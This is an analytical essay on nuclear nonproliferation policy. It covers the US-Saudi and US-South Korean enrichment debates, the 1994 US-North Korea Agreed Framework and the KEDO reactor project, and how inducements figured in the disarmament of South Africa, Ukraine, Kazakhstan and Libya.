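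Saudi Arabia may get an enrichment plant under a nuclear cooperation agreement that American and Saudi ministers signed in July 2026. The agreement doesn't meet the American "gold standard", which bans enrichment and reprocessing and requires the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, explains that the two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable. If they conclude that it would be, American companies might build and run a plant there and keep the technology from Saudi staff. If not, Saudi Arabia could reportedly still enrich by itself or with another partner after ten years.

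The agreement also includes weaker inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) points out that the agreement's special safeguards cover only sites where the two countries cooperate, and don't let inspectors investigate suspicions at undeclared sites. Nuclear Engineering International replies, in effect, that American law has never required a partner to renounce enrichment, only to get consent before enriching American material.

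Trump has added to the confusion by saying the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel, which isn't in the text. NucNet reports that he also said the deal didn't allow enrichment. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to enter into force in December 2026, though a new Congress could still obstruct it.

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, so it won't need enrichment for electricity soon. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted the full fuel cycle, and later that it would use its own uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. This commercial argument is weak unless the kingdom plans a large reactor fleet or exports. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman spoke more directly about nuclear weapons in a 2023 interview quoted by ThePrint, saying of Iran, "If they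 get one, we have to get one."

South Korea has a much better commercial case for enrichment. It runs 26 reactors and imports all their fuel. On the earlier assumptions, a fleet of that size would use more than three million separative work units a year, enough to keep a commercial plant busy. South Korea agreed in the early 1970s to forgo enrichment, but a 2015 agreement set up a joint commission that could approve enrichment up to 20 percent (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*). In November 2025 the United States went further, saying in a fact sheet that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing (reproduced in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025).

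US-South Korean talks began in June 2026. Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* (2026) linked Seoul's request to its plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which isn't a civilian need. By July the talks were going more slowly than expected, according to the Korean news analysis *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* (유, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung rejects calls for a South Korean bomb, though most of the public supports one in opinion polls.

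| State | Power reactors running | Enrichment as of December 2026 | Additional Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 4 | Renounced | Yes |
| South Korea | 26 | None; seeking American agreement | Yes |
| Brazil | 2 | Small national plant | No |
| Iran | 1 | Insists on it; most plants destroyed or damaged | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | None; joint study planned | No |

The number of reactors doesn't predict who wants to enrich. Allowing one country to enrich also raises demand in others. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued within days of the Saudi signing that Seoul had a far stronger record and deserved at least as much.

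### Distrust, prestige, commerce and hedging

If governments refused guarantees mainly because they distrusted suppliers, better guarantees should lead them to stockpile finished fuel, sign with several suppliers, and lose interest in an enrichment plant as their supply became more secure. The Emirates did roughly this. Iran's enrichment grew after Russian fuel arrived, which is hard to explain by distrust alone. Distrust better explains how Iran bargained, especially its reluctance to send uranium away before it got anything in return.

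Suppliers have recently given buyers new reasons to doubt their fuel supply. In 2024 the United States banned Russian enriched uranium, with temporary exceptions, and Russia responded by restricting exports. The United States is now trying to rebuild its enrichment industry, and an official said it has put about $3 billion into enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). If enough of that capacity gets built, South Korea's worry about supply should ease, and it will be easier to tell whether that worry explains its interest in having its own enrichment plant.

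A desire for prestige may explain why governments rejected some offers on principle. The Shah's officials objected to a multinational plant because it treated Iran differently, and the editorial in The Korea Times is largely about rank. A fuel guarantee can't satisfy a desire for prestige, because it marks the customer as a state that others don't trust to enrich uranium. A jointly owned plant on the country's own soil might satisfy it, which is presumably why Iran kept suggesting one. But the government could seize the machines in such a plant, as Kissinger recognized.

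Hedging best explains why these states insisted on national control. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes several kinds of hedging. Some governments only hold the technology, some keep it as insurance in case an ally abandons them, and others prepare much of a weapon but stop short of the political decision to build it. Japan and South Korea fit the insurance type. Iran looks like the third type after 2003, when its coordinated weapons work had ended, according to a later IAEA assessment. Saudi Arabia has announced the condition under which it would want a bomb, but it lacks the means to build one.

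Fuhrmann finds in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that hedging states also gain some deterrence and influence from being able to build a weapon, but that this ability can provoke conflict and arms races. Iran has faced considerable conflict over its program. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent gave it a bargaining position with Washington but also gave Israel and the United States a reason to attack. Some governments may conclude that staying near the threshold is dangerous and others that Iran should have crossed it, so the effect on demand for weapons elsewhere could go either way.

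A fuel guarantee does little to reduce a weapon's value to a state that wants to keep the option of building one, because the state still faces the same threat, rival and unreliable ally. The guarantee can, however, raise what the state would lose by starting a weapons program. It can also help identify governments that want more than electricity. A government that wants only electricity has little reason to refuse cheap and secure fuel, so a refusal is a warning sign, though a weak one if the supplier has broken promises before.

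Fuhrmann argues that suppliers should require every customer to refrain from building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Brewer and colleagues advise flexibility, because a customer that dislikes American terms can now buy from Russia or China, which leaves the United States less able to monitor the program or threaten to cut off supply. The Saudi agreement is about as flexible on this point as it can be, and it also gives up the Additional Protocol, which Brewer and colleagues count among the controls that the United States used to secure through its exports.

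## The reactors promised to North Korea in 1994

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to shut down and eventually demolish the reactors that made its plutonium. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two power reactors. Each side promised more than under a fuel guarantee, which required a government only to do without an enrichment plant. North Korea stopped making plutonium for eight years, never received a working reactor, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

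### From Soviet training to the Agreed Framework

North Korea had received civilian nuclear help before. Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055* describes how a Soviet program modeled on Atoms for Peace trained several hundred North Koreans and built a research reactor at Yongbyon in the 1960s. By the 1970s North Korean specialists could start a nuclear program without foreign help. They chose gas-cooled graphite reactors, which run on natural uranium and don't require an enrichment plant. These reactors suited a country that wanted its own electricity supply, but they were also well suited to making plutonium.

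North Korea started up a 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and began building two more, of 50 and 200 megawatts. Lawrence's *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) estimates that the small reactor could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and that all three could have made about thirty bombs' worth. In March 1993, during a dispute with the IAEA over inspections of its past plutonium work, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. That summer its negotiators proposed trading the graphite reactors for Western light water reactors. The United States and North Korea came close to war before they signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994.

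The *Agreed Framework* (Atomic Archive, 1994) required North Korea to freeze its graphite reactors and related plants within a month, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and stay in the NPT. The United States would arrange for light water reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts, with a target date of 2003. It would also arrange for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. Both countries would reduce barriers to trade within three months and move toward full diplomatic relations. The United States would also give a formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

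American officials described the oil as compensation for lost energy. Burning 500,000 tons a year in an ordinary power station would produce about 220 megawatts of electricity continuously, roughly what the three graphite reactors would have supplied if the North had completed them all. Only the 5-megawatt reactor was running, so the North received far more energy than it gave up. The promised reactors would have had almost eight times the capacity of all three.

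The 1994 agreement let North Korea postpone its hardest concessions. It did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium work until the consortium had built a "significant portion" of the project, but it had to do so before any key nuclear components arrived. It would start dismantling its graphite reactors when the first light water reactor was complete and finish when the second was. Senator John McCain objected that the North would receive a $2 billion reactor before it began to dismantle anything.

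### Why light water reactors, and what risk remained

The plutonium in used light water fuel is much less useful for weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists (1996) explained, and the operator has to shut the reactor down to remove the fuel, which makes diversion easier to detect. Lawrence adds that satellites can see a shutdown and that inspectors can count the sealed fuel assemblies. North Korea also couldn't make the enriched fuel, so its suppliers could stop deliveries if it broke the agreement.

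The two reactors would still have produced about 400 kilograms of plutonium a year, probably more than the three graphite reactors. Together they would have discharged 40 tonnes of used fuel annually, about 1 percent of it plutonium. To use the plutonium, North Korea would have needed a new reprocessing plant and would have lost its future fuel supply, but it would have kept any used fuel already in the country. In 2004 the European Union's representative on the consortium's board suggested that the consortium run the reactors itself, under IAEA supervision, for thirty to fifty years. That would have reduced the risk of North Korea using the plutonium, but nobody took up the suggestion.

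### Who paid, and how far the work got

The United States led the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), but paid for none of the reactor construction. According to The Japan Times' *Japan signs pact for North Korea reactors* (2000), South Korea pledged $3.22 billion of the estimated $4.6 billion and Japan pledged $1 billion, leaving about $380 million to come from others. Congress barred American funding for the reactors, and the Clinton administration promised to limit its contribution to KEDO to $30 million a year, or $60 for each ton of oil promised. Lawrence finds that KEDO went into deficit and that a lack of American funding delayed both the oil and the construction.

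Most of the dates below come from KEDO's own history and from KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1995 | The United States, South Korea and Japan found KEDO |
| December 1995 | KEDO and North Korea sign the supply agreement |
| August 1997 | KEDO signs a contract for preliminary work at the site, Kumho |
| December 1999 | KEDO signs the main contract, worth $4.182 billion |
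| September 2001 | Excavation for the reactor buildings begins |
| August 2002 | Workers pour the first concrete |
| November 2002 | KEDO's board stops the oil, starting with December's delivery |
| December 2002 to January 2003 | North Korea expels inspectors, announces its withdrawal from the NPT and resumes operations at Yongbyon |
| December 2003 | KEDO suspends construction |
| January 2006 | The last workers leave |
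| May 2006 | KEDO's board ends the project |

Workers poured the first concrete almost eight years after the Agreed Framework and only months before 2003, the target year for both reactors. A reactor of this size usually takes at least five years to build after the first concrete, so the first could hardly have run before 2007. Some of the delay came from disputes over who would supply the reactors and in what order each side would act, and some came from the site, where the South Korean contractor had to bring everything in by sea and level a 60-meter hill.

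In *The Unfinished Project*, KEDO's chairman, Chang (2006), put the project at 35 percent complete after $1.5 billion of spending. Asia Economy's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* gives 34.5 percent. Both figures presumably include the housing, roads, breakwater and factory-made parts, because workers had built very little of the reactors themselves. At the first unit, they had poured foundations and installed eight rings of the containment building's liner.

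In 2024, South Korea was still paying for the project and had spent 1.88 trillion won on interest, more than the 1.37 trillion it had lent. KEDO sends North Korea a damages claim every year, and in 2011 the North made its own demand for $5.7 billion, according to The Korea Times' *NK demands $5.7 bil. over failed energy project* (2011).

Even finished reactors might have produced no electricity. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), by someone who left Kumho on the last ship, lists three problems KEDO hadn't solved. North Korea's grid needed an expensive upgrade before it could use the power, the US Senate had to approve a nuclear cooperation agreement before key components could be delivered, and suppliers wanted protection from liability for accidents.

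### What the freeze prevented

The 5-megawatt reactor alone could have made up to eight bombs' worth of plutonium between 1994 and 2002. How much more North Korea could have made depends on when it would have finished the two larger reactors. A single year with all three running would have added about thirty bombs' worth. Chang cites experts who thought the freeze had prevented "several tens" of bombs. That estimate assumes North Korea would have finished at least one of the larger reactors despite its economic collapse in the 1990s.

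Lawrence calculates that by 2002 the North had given up more than 98 percent of its emerging plutonium complex. The two unfinished reactors accounted for 250 of the 255 planned megawatts, or 98 percent, so the figure seems to describe future capacity rather than existing production. But the loss proved permanent, because both reactors fell into ruin during the freeze.

The freeze also left enough plutonium in the country for several bombs. The Yongbyon reactor's used fuel, about 8,000 rods, contained 25 to 30 kilograms of it. By May 1997 technicians had sealed about 80 percent of the rods in steel containers for eventual shipment abroad (Arms Control Association, 1997). But North Korea didn't have to start sending the rods away until the promised reactors' nuclear components began to arrive, and the components never arrived. In 2003 North Korea announced that it had reprocessed the rods.

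Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who repeatedly visited Yongbyon, estimated the arsenal's growth in *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021). The estimates are no weapons in 2000, material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020, all with high uncertainty. The stored rods could have supplied roughly the amount estimated for 2008.

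At the end of 2020, North Korea had an estimated 25 to 48 kilograms of plutonium and 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At 25 kilograms per bomb, the uranium would be enough for 26 to 36 weapons, and the plutonium for perhaps five to ten. The freeze therefore seems to have limited North Korea's plutonium long after the freeze ended, but most of the later arsenal probably depends on enrichment, which it didn't stop.

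### The centrifuges

In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly told North Korean officials that the United States knew about their secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Chang writes that they admitted it. *Did North Korea Cheat* examines how much credible evidence supported the accusation. North Korea eventually built an enrichment program, so the doubt is mainly about how far it had got by 2002. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* describes the 2002 program as a "fledging" centrifuge program that had probably produced no highly enriched uranium.

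The Agreed Framework didn't mention enrichment by name, but it committed North Korea to "consistently take steps" to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment and reprocessing. American officials said the North's secret enrichment program violated both the letter and the spirit of the deal, according to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The wording is loose enough that a violation of the letter is arguable, but the program plainly went against the deal's purpose.

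The program is also evidence that North Korea's leaders still saw value in being able to build nuclear weapons, though they may have meant to do so only if the deal collapsed. A government that had lost interest in the weapons would have had little reason to look for a second way to make them, especially with no power reactor of its own to fuel.

Lawrence reports that the North's uranium program appears, from the available intelligence, to have stayed dormant until 1997, four years after the North first proposed the trade. That is a long wait if its leaders had planned from the beginning to replace plutonium with uranium. He thinks they revived the program as a hedge when the American commitment began to look doubtful. The events of 1997 only partly fit that account. The reactor project was months behind schedule that spring, but in the second half of the year KEDO began work at Kumho and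 the European Union joined. Intelligence agencies are also bad at finding small centrifuge programs, so the work may have resumed earlier.

### Why did North Korea want reactors?

President George W. Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honored the agreement while North Korea had been enriching uranium. Many analysts go further and argue that the North never meant to stop and used the deal to buy time. Two of the American officials Lawrence interviewed, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, blamed the collapse entirely on North Korean cheating.

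Lawrence argues that a need for electricity doesn't explain what North Korea asked for. Coal-fired power stations would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to its grid, and the country mines coal, so it could have fuelled them without foreign help. Instead it chose reactors it couldn't run without the West. It also risked losing the deal in a dispute over whether the reactors would count as American or South Korean, which shouldn't matter to a government that only wants electricity.

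In his account, the North wanted proof that the United States would keep its promises. Once it had dismantled its plutonium plants, Washington would have had no obvious reason to continue with diplomatic relations, which is the commitment problem familiar from bargaining theory. A written promise wouldn't solve this. A light water reactor might, because builders pay about 70 percent of the cost of nuclear power before they get any electricity, and suppliers then have to cooperate on fuel, safety and insurance for decades. North Korea's foreign ministry called the reactors "a physical guarantee" of confidence building. (Lawrence dates the statement to September 2006, but it seems to be the one that Chang places a year earlier.)

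The best evidence for Lawrence may be South Korea's offer in July 2005 to send the North two million kilowatts of electricity, the same as the reactors' full capacity, if the North dismantled its nuclear program and KEDO's project ended. The North kept asking for reactors. Chang attributes this to its desperate need for energy, but the offer would have met that need sooner than the reactors. Apart from wanting a sign of commitment, the North may have disliked relying on a power line that Seoul could quickly switch off. It may also have wanted the prestige of a nuclear industry or the plutonium in the used fuel.

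Lawrence is less convincing when he argues that a plan to cheat would make no sense because the North would have been giving up a well-developed plutonium program for a uranium program that didn't yet exist. But the North kept the small reactor and the used fuel, and it restarted the reactor soon after the deal collapsed. It lost the two larger reactors, which it might not have been able to finish anyway. Slow construction would also have suited a government that was stalling, because it would receive oil for years before having to dismantle anything. I think Lawrence explains the negotiations better than his opponents do, but he hasn't ruled out that the North wanted both a new relationship with Washington and a bomb in reserve.

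Lawrence's argument also helps explain why the reactors were a weak guarantee. South Korea and Japan had paid for most of the work, so the United States could abandon the project and lose little. He blames Congress for this arrangement, because senators treated the reactors as a reward for bad behavior and wanted to spend as little on them as possible.

### The choice in 2002

Hecker's argument is mostly about the American decision of 2002 and doesn't depend on whether North Korea was sincere. According to the Berggruen Institute article, in October 2002 the North had no nuclear weapons, less than a few kilograms of separated plutonium and a frozen reactor. Ending the oil deliveries removed the North's main reason to keep the freeze, and the United States got no limit on the centrifuges in return. In Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Hinge Points*, Hecker calls it "disastrous"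 to walk away and "let North Korea build the bomb".

The United States could have kept the plutonium freeze while it negotiated over enrichment, although this would have meant aiding a government it believed was cheating. Lawrence notes that the North later tried several times to bargain with its uranium program, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted limits on enrichment. The plutonium freeze was working in 2002, and inspectors could confirm it. By January 2003 they had left, and the North was free to reprocess the used fuel. Hecker seems to me right on the narrow question of capacity.

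Hecker's conclusion about what the North wanted is less clear. The subtitle of *North Korea's Choice* (Hecker, Lee and Braun 2010), "Bombs over Electricity", suggests that the government preferred weapons. His later argument about missed chances suggests that American policy could have changed what the North did. Both can be true if the North had always valued the bomb but would have postponed or limited its weapons program for a good enough offer.

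### Evidence that could settle the argument

North Korean records from 1993 to 1997 would help most, especially any order to buy centrifuges and the reasons given for it. Lawrence's account would be hard to defend if the leadership had approved a uranium route to the bomb before it signed the deal, or had planned to restart plutonium production whatever KEDO delivered. If officials had asked for centrifuges because the oil was late or Congress had refused to pay, his account would be much stronger. The regime may not have had a single intention, since American analysts noticed a dispute within it in July 1993 between conservatives, who warned that light water reactors would make the country dependent, and others, who wanted the reactors as an opening to the West.

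Without those records, the rate of centrifuge purchases would be useful evidence. If the purchases were a hedge against American unreliability, they should have sped up when KEDO fell behind and slowed when KEDO made progress, such as after the main contract took effect in February 2000. A program that the North always meant to finish should have grown steadily as its engineers became more skilled. Lawrence finds that the North's nuclear activity did vary with KEDO's progress, but KEDO's troubles and the North's technical ability both increased over time, so the correlation could be misleading.

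The Agreed Framework required North Korea to let the IAEA investigate its past plutonium work before the reactors' nuclear components arrived. This would have been a good test of the North's intentions, but the deal ended before it could happen. A refusal would have stopped the project and made the case that the North was being deceptive much stronger. If the North had agreed, it would have shown that it was willing to give up some of its secrets for the reactors, although it could still have hidden centrifuges elsewhere.

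### A half-delivered offer as a test of satisfaction

The deal shows that oil, promised reactors and the prospect of better relations could together persuade a government still interested in the bomb to accept a limit on plutonium. It can't show whether civilian benefits satisfy a government that wants weapons, because North Korea never received the reactors, the main benefit.

Even completed reactors wouldn't have been a clean test of whether civilian nuclear benefits change a state's desire for weapons. They would have come with diplomatic relations and a promise that the United States wouldn't attack with nuclear weapons, which might have reduced the North's fear and so its desire for a bomb. They would also have made the North's economy dependent on foreign fuel, so any restraint might have come from that dependence rather than from satisfaction with the benefits. The 38 North article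 calls it regrettable that Kim Jong Il never had to choose between the electricity and his weapons program, and says there is no way of knowing what he would have done.

The cross-national datasets have no category for a country that freezes one route to the bomb and later starts on another. North Korea's weapons program began before the 1994 deal, so the deal can't affect any estimate of why states start programs. Kroenig's data end in 2000. Extending them to 2006 would add North Korea to the three recipients of sensitive assistance that got the bomb. It would also weaken his finding that states with foreign help on a reactor were less likely to get the bomb, since the Soviet Union had built North Korea's research reactor.

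If Miller counts North Korea as having had an energy program, the only reactors that could qualify are its own graphite ones and the two that KEDO left unfinished. Counting KEDO's 1995 supply agreement as ordinary civilian assistance would be even more misleading, because a dataset would then show North Korea receiving civilian help and later building a bomb, even though it was offered that help because of its weapons program.

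## What inducements did in South Africa, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Libya

North Korea bargained for years over its weapons program without giving it up, but other states have abandoned theirs, which political scientists call rollback. In the mid-2000s, the Carnegie Endowment listed sixteen states that had abandoned nuclear weapons or weapons programs since the late 1970s. Among them, South Africa dismantled six bombs it had built, Ukraine and Kazakhstan sent Soviet warheads to Russia, and Libya handed over a program it had bought largely on the black market.

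All four countries gained something around the time they disarmed, but the gains don't always explain the decision. South Africa disarmed even though it had been offered almost nothing. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had turned against nuclear weapons before anyone offered to pay them, though money and promises affected what they did next. Libya came closest to trading its program for benefits, and it mainly wanted an end to sanctions and some confidence that the United States wouldn't overthrow its government. Civilian nuclear supplies were a large part of the bargain only in Ukraine.

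### South Africa's bombs and its reactor fuel

The United States first tried to use South Africa's dependence on American fuel as leverage. In 1975 and 1976 the Ford administration stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI-1 research reactor and refused to refund what South Africa had already paid. President Carter then withheld fuel that the United States had contracted to supply for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town unless South Africa joined the NPT. Both sites were under IAEA safeguards, so officials in Pretoria felt that Washington was punishing the part of their program they had opened to inspectors.

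Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that pressure works only if a government believes giving in will end the punishment. In the chapter *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, Pauly finds that South Africa's leaders took the threats seriously but expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed the treaty. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, explained the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

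South Africa made one concession in exchange for fuel. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan agreed to let it have fuel for Koeberg, and its foreign minister, Pik Botha, promised not to test a nuclear device without first consulting Washington. Botha would not agree to join the NPT, because he considered speculation about a South African bomb a useful deterrent and joining would end it. In December 1982 South Africa finished its first bomb that an aircraft could carry.

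A South African cabinet committee reviewed the weapons program in September 1985, when sanctions were hurting the country badly. It kept the plan for seven weapons and approved new facilities. By then the Koeberg nuclear power plant was producing electricity, so South Africa had the main civilian benefit of nuclear technology and still wanted nuclear weapons.

The weapons were also cheap, costing 20 to 25 million rand a year (roughly $10 million) by the late 1980s. One report that Pauly cites put the total cost of financial sanctions at $15 billion to $27 billion. South Africa would have had a strong reason to give up the bombs if that alone had brought relief from those sanctions, but American officials could not offer such a deal. When Botha showed some willingness in 1986 to bargain over the NPT, an American diplomat told him that Congress would require political reform before it allowed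 wider relief.

South Africa's circumstances changed before its nuclear policy did. Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, expecting to negotiate an end to white minority rule, and ordered the bombs dismantled. Pauly accepts the usual explanation that white leaders didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by Nelson Mandela's African National Congress. De Klerk also disliked the weapons on moral grounds, and officials' support for the program had weakened.

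South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted most American sanctions the same day. The conditions in American law for ending the wider sanctions concerned apartheid, such as freeing political prisoners and repealing racial laws, so the timing is weak evidence of a trade. VeSPoTec's *Disarmament dividend*, a summary of research by the historian Robin Möser, gives some weight to acceptance abroad as a motive, because secretly keeping the bombs would have damaged the new South Africa's legitimacy. De Klerk's government may well have wanted that acceptance, but it would have had much the same reasons to disarm if no foreign government had offered anything specific for the weapons.

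### Ukraine's warheads as a source of reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine. Russia had removed the smaller tactical weapons by May 1992. Moscow held the launch codes for the strategic missiles, and Ukraine had no plant that could enrich uranium or make and maintain warheads. But it had a large missile industry and many experienced engineers, so it might have gained control of some of the weapons if given enough time and money.

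When Ukraine's parliament declared sovereignty in July 1990, it promised not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. No foreign government had offered payment for this. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and a non-nuclear Ukraine would find it easier to leave the Soviet military system. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), a history based on Ukrainian, American and other archives, shows how this commitment became harder to keep once the country was independent and had to deal with Russia.

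In 1992 and 1993 Ukrainian politicians began to claim the warheads as their country's property. They wanted compensation for the uranium and plutonium inside, and they wanted security guarantees, partly because Russian politicians were disputing Ukraine's right to Crimea. In November 1993 parliament approved the START arms reduction treaty with conditions that would have left more than half of the warheads in place for the time being.

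The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine reached a settlement in January 1994. Within ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia. The fuel would supply five large reactors for a year, based on the earlier estimate of 20 tonnes per reactor. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to help pay for the fuel and give Ukraine at least $175 million toward dismantling. Ukraine needed the fuel because nuclear power provided about a third of its electricity, its reactor fuel came from Russia, and its economy was collapsing.

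Ukraine's deal was the closest any of the four came to exchanging weapons for civilian nuclear benefits, but it isn't good evidence that such benefits satisfy a desire for the bomb. Ukraine had its reactors long before the deal, and its politicians saw the fuel as compensation for something they owned. The exchange was well designed, though, because fuel and warheads moved in stages over the same months. Neither side had to wait years for the other, as North Korea later did for its reactors.

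Ukraine's accession to the NPT took effect on December 5, 1994, the day it signed the Budapest Memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. The three powers promised to respect its independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek UN Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

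Budjeryn emphasizes the influence of the NPT, which recognized only five nuclear powers and had no category for a new state with a partial claim to another country's arsenal. Keeping the weapons would have risked isolating Ukraine from the Western governments whose recognition and money it needed. That pressure probably mattered more to the final outcome than the fuel did. But the parliamentary vote of November 1993 suggests that compensation and assurances affected when Ukraine disarmed and whether it disarmed completely.

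### Kazakhstan's test site and its uranium

Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 strategic warheads, but its public strongly disliked nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan, and a mass movement against the tests began in 1989. Nursultan Nazarbayev, then the republic's leader, closed the site in August 1991, months before independence.

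Kazakhstan had closed a test site, but for some months in 1992 Nazarbayev was ambiguous about whether it would give up the missiles. Togzhan Kassenova's *Atomic Steppe* (2022) describes a new state between Russia and China that wanted recognition, foreign investment and some protection for its borders. In May 1992 Kazakhstan signed a collective security treaty with Russia and several other former Soviet republics. Eight days later, in Lisbon, it promised to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons.

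Most of the economic benefits came after that promise. The American oil company Chevron signed an agreement to develop the huge Tengiz field in April 1993, although talks had begun in Soviet times. Kazakhstan's parliament approved the NPT that December, during a visit by Vice President Al Gore, and the two countries agreed on about $85 million in American aid for dismantling. In February 1994 President Clinton announced that other American aid would rise from $91 million to $311 million a year. Nazarbayev could reasonably have expected some of this when he made his promise, so the order of events doesn't rule out an inducement. But Kazakhstan had few means of maintaining the weapons, and keeping them would have made it much harder to attract investors.

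The best-known purchase came in November 1994, when an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, to Tennessee in an operation called Project Sapphire. At 25 kilograms a bomb, it was enough for about 24 weapons. Kazakhstan got roughly $25 million in money and goods. The purchase reduced what the country could build, but it doesn't explain why Kazakhstan gave up the warheads, because it had joined the NPT nine months earlier.

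### Libya and the Soviet reactor

Libya started its weapons program before it received any significant civilian nuclear aid. *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly's chapter on Libya in the same book, dates the program to 1970, a year after Muammar Qaddafi took power. Qaddafi wanted prestige in the Arab world and a counter to Israel's bomb. In the 1970s his representatives tried to buy a finished weapon from China, Pakistan and India.

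In 1975 the Soviet Union agreed to sell Libya a 10-megawatt research reactor on condition that it ratify the NPT. Libya ratified, and the reactor started up at Tajoura, near Tripoli, in 1983. A year later Libyan scientists used it for experiments in separating plutonium, which violated Libya's safeguards agreement. The deal got Libya to ratify the treaty but did not noticeably reduce Qaddafi's interest in a bomb.

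It didn't give him much capacity either. At the end of the 1970s, IAEA advisers found that Libya was buying expensive equipment that stood idle for lack of trained staff. A uranium conversion plant arrived from Japan in 1986 without assembly instructions, and Libyans didn't finish assembling it until 1998.

American pressure seems to have increased Libya's desire for nuclear weapons. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a Berlin nightclub, the United States bombed targets in Libya, including one of Qaddafi's homes. Qaddafi began to speak of a nuclear bomb as protection against American attack. A senior Libyan official later told the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer that the strikes had strengthened the regime's commitment to its nuclear weapons program.

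Libya's bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 made a settlement harder. Another official told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya tried to offer up its weapons program before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992 but got a cool response. In 1998 Washington and London separated the disputes, so that UN sanctions would end if Libya dealt with Lockerbie, while American sanctions would depend on its weapons programs. Libya handed over two suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

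Secret talks with the United States began the next month, but Qaddafi kept the nuclear program going in case they failed. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid A. Q. Khan's network $100 million to $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. The package included a Chinese warhead design.

### Did force or bargaining persuade Qaddafi?

President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to disarm. Cheney often pointed out that Libya renounced its weapons programs five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003. Martin Indyk, who had led the earlier American talks, replied that Libya's disarmament hadn't required a war. Libya's prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said his government had studied the country's future and acted in its own interest.

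The dates are strong evidence against Cheney's version. Qaddafi's son Seif approached British intelligence in early 2003, and negotiations opened in March, before the invasion of Iraq. In October American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya and privately told the Libyans what they had found. By December 12 Libyan officials had admitted that they wanted nuclear weapons and had surrendered the warhead design. Saddam's capture two days later made Qaddafi hesitate, and he went ahead only after the British prime minister, Tony Blair, promised by phone that Britain and the United States would respond well.

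Pauly concludes that threats weren't enough until Qaddafi believed he could avoid the punishment. Libyan officials repeatedly admitted only what the other side already knew, which suggests they feared a full confession would be used as an excuse for war. Qaddafi's son Seif said the discreet handling of the seized ship had reassured his father.

That evidence is persuasive about the last few months, but it can't fully separate the effect of bargaining from the effect of force. American troops were already gathering around Iraq when Seif made contact, and Pauly agrees that the war made Qaddafi more willing to take a risk. Most of the detail also comes from participants who wanted credit for their diplomacy, and nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's records after 2011.

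Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, credit a balance of force and diplomacy. They argue that coercion failed under Reagan, had mixed results in the 1990s and succeeded once Washington limited its aims, linked each side's concessions to the other's and kept its threats credible. They also consider whether powerful Libyans passed foreign pressure on to Qaddafi or shielded him from it. That pressure was considerable by 2003, when oil production was half its 1970s peak and a quarter of the workforce was unemployed.

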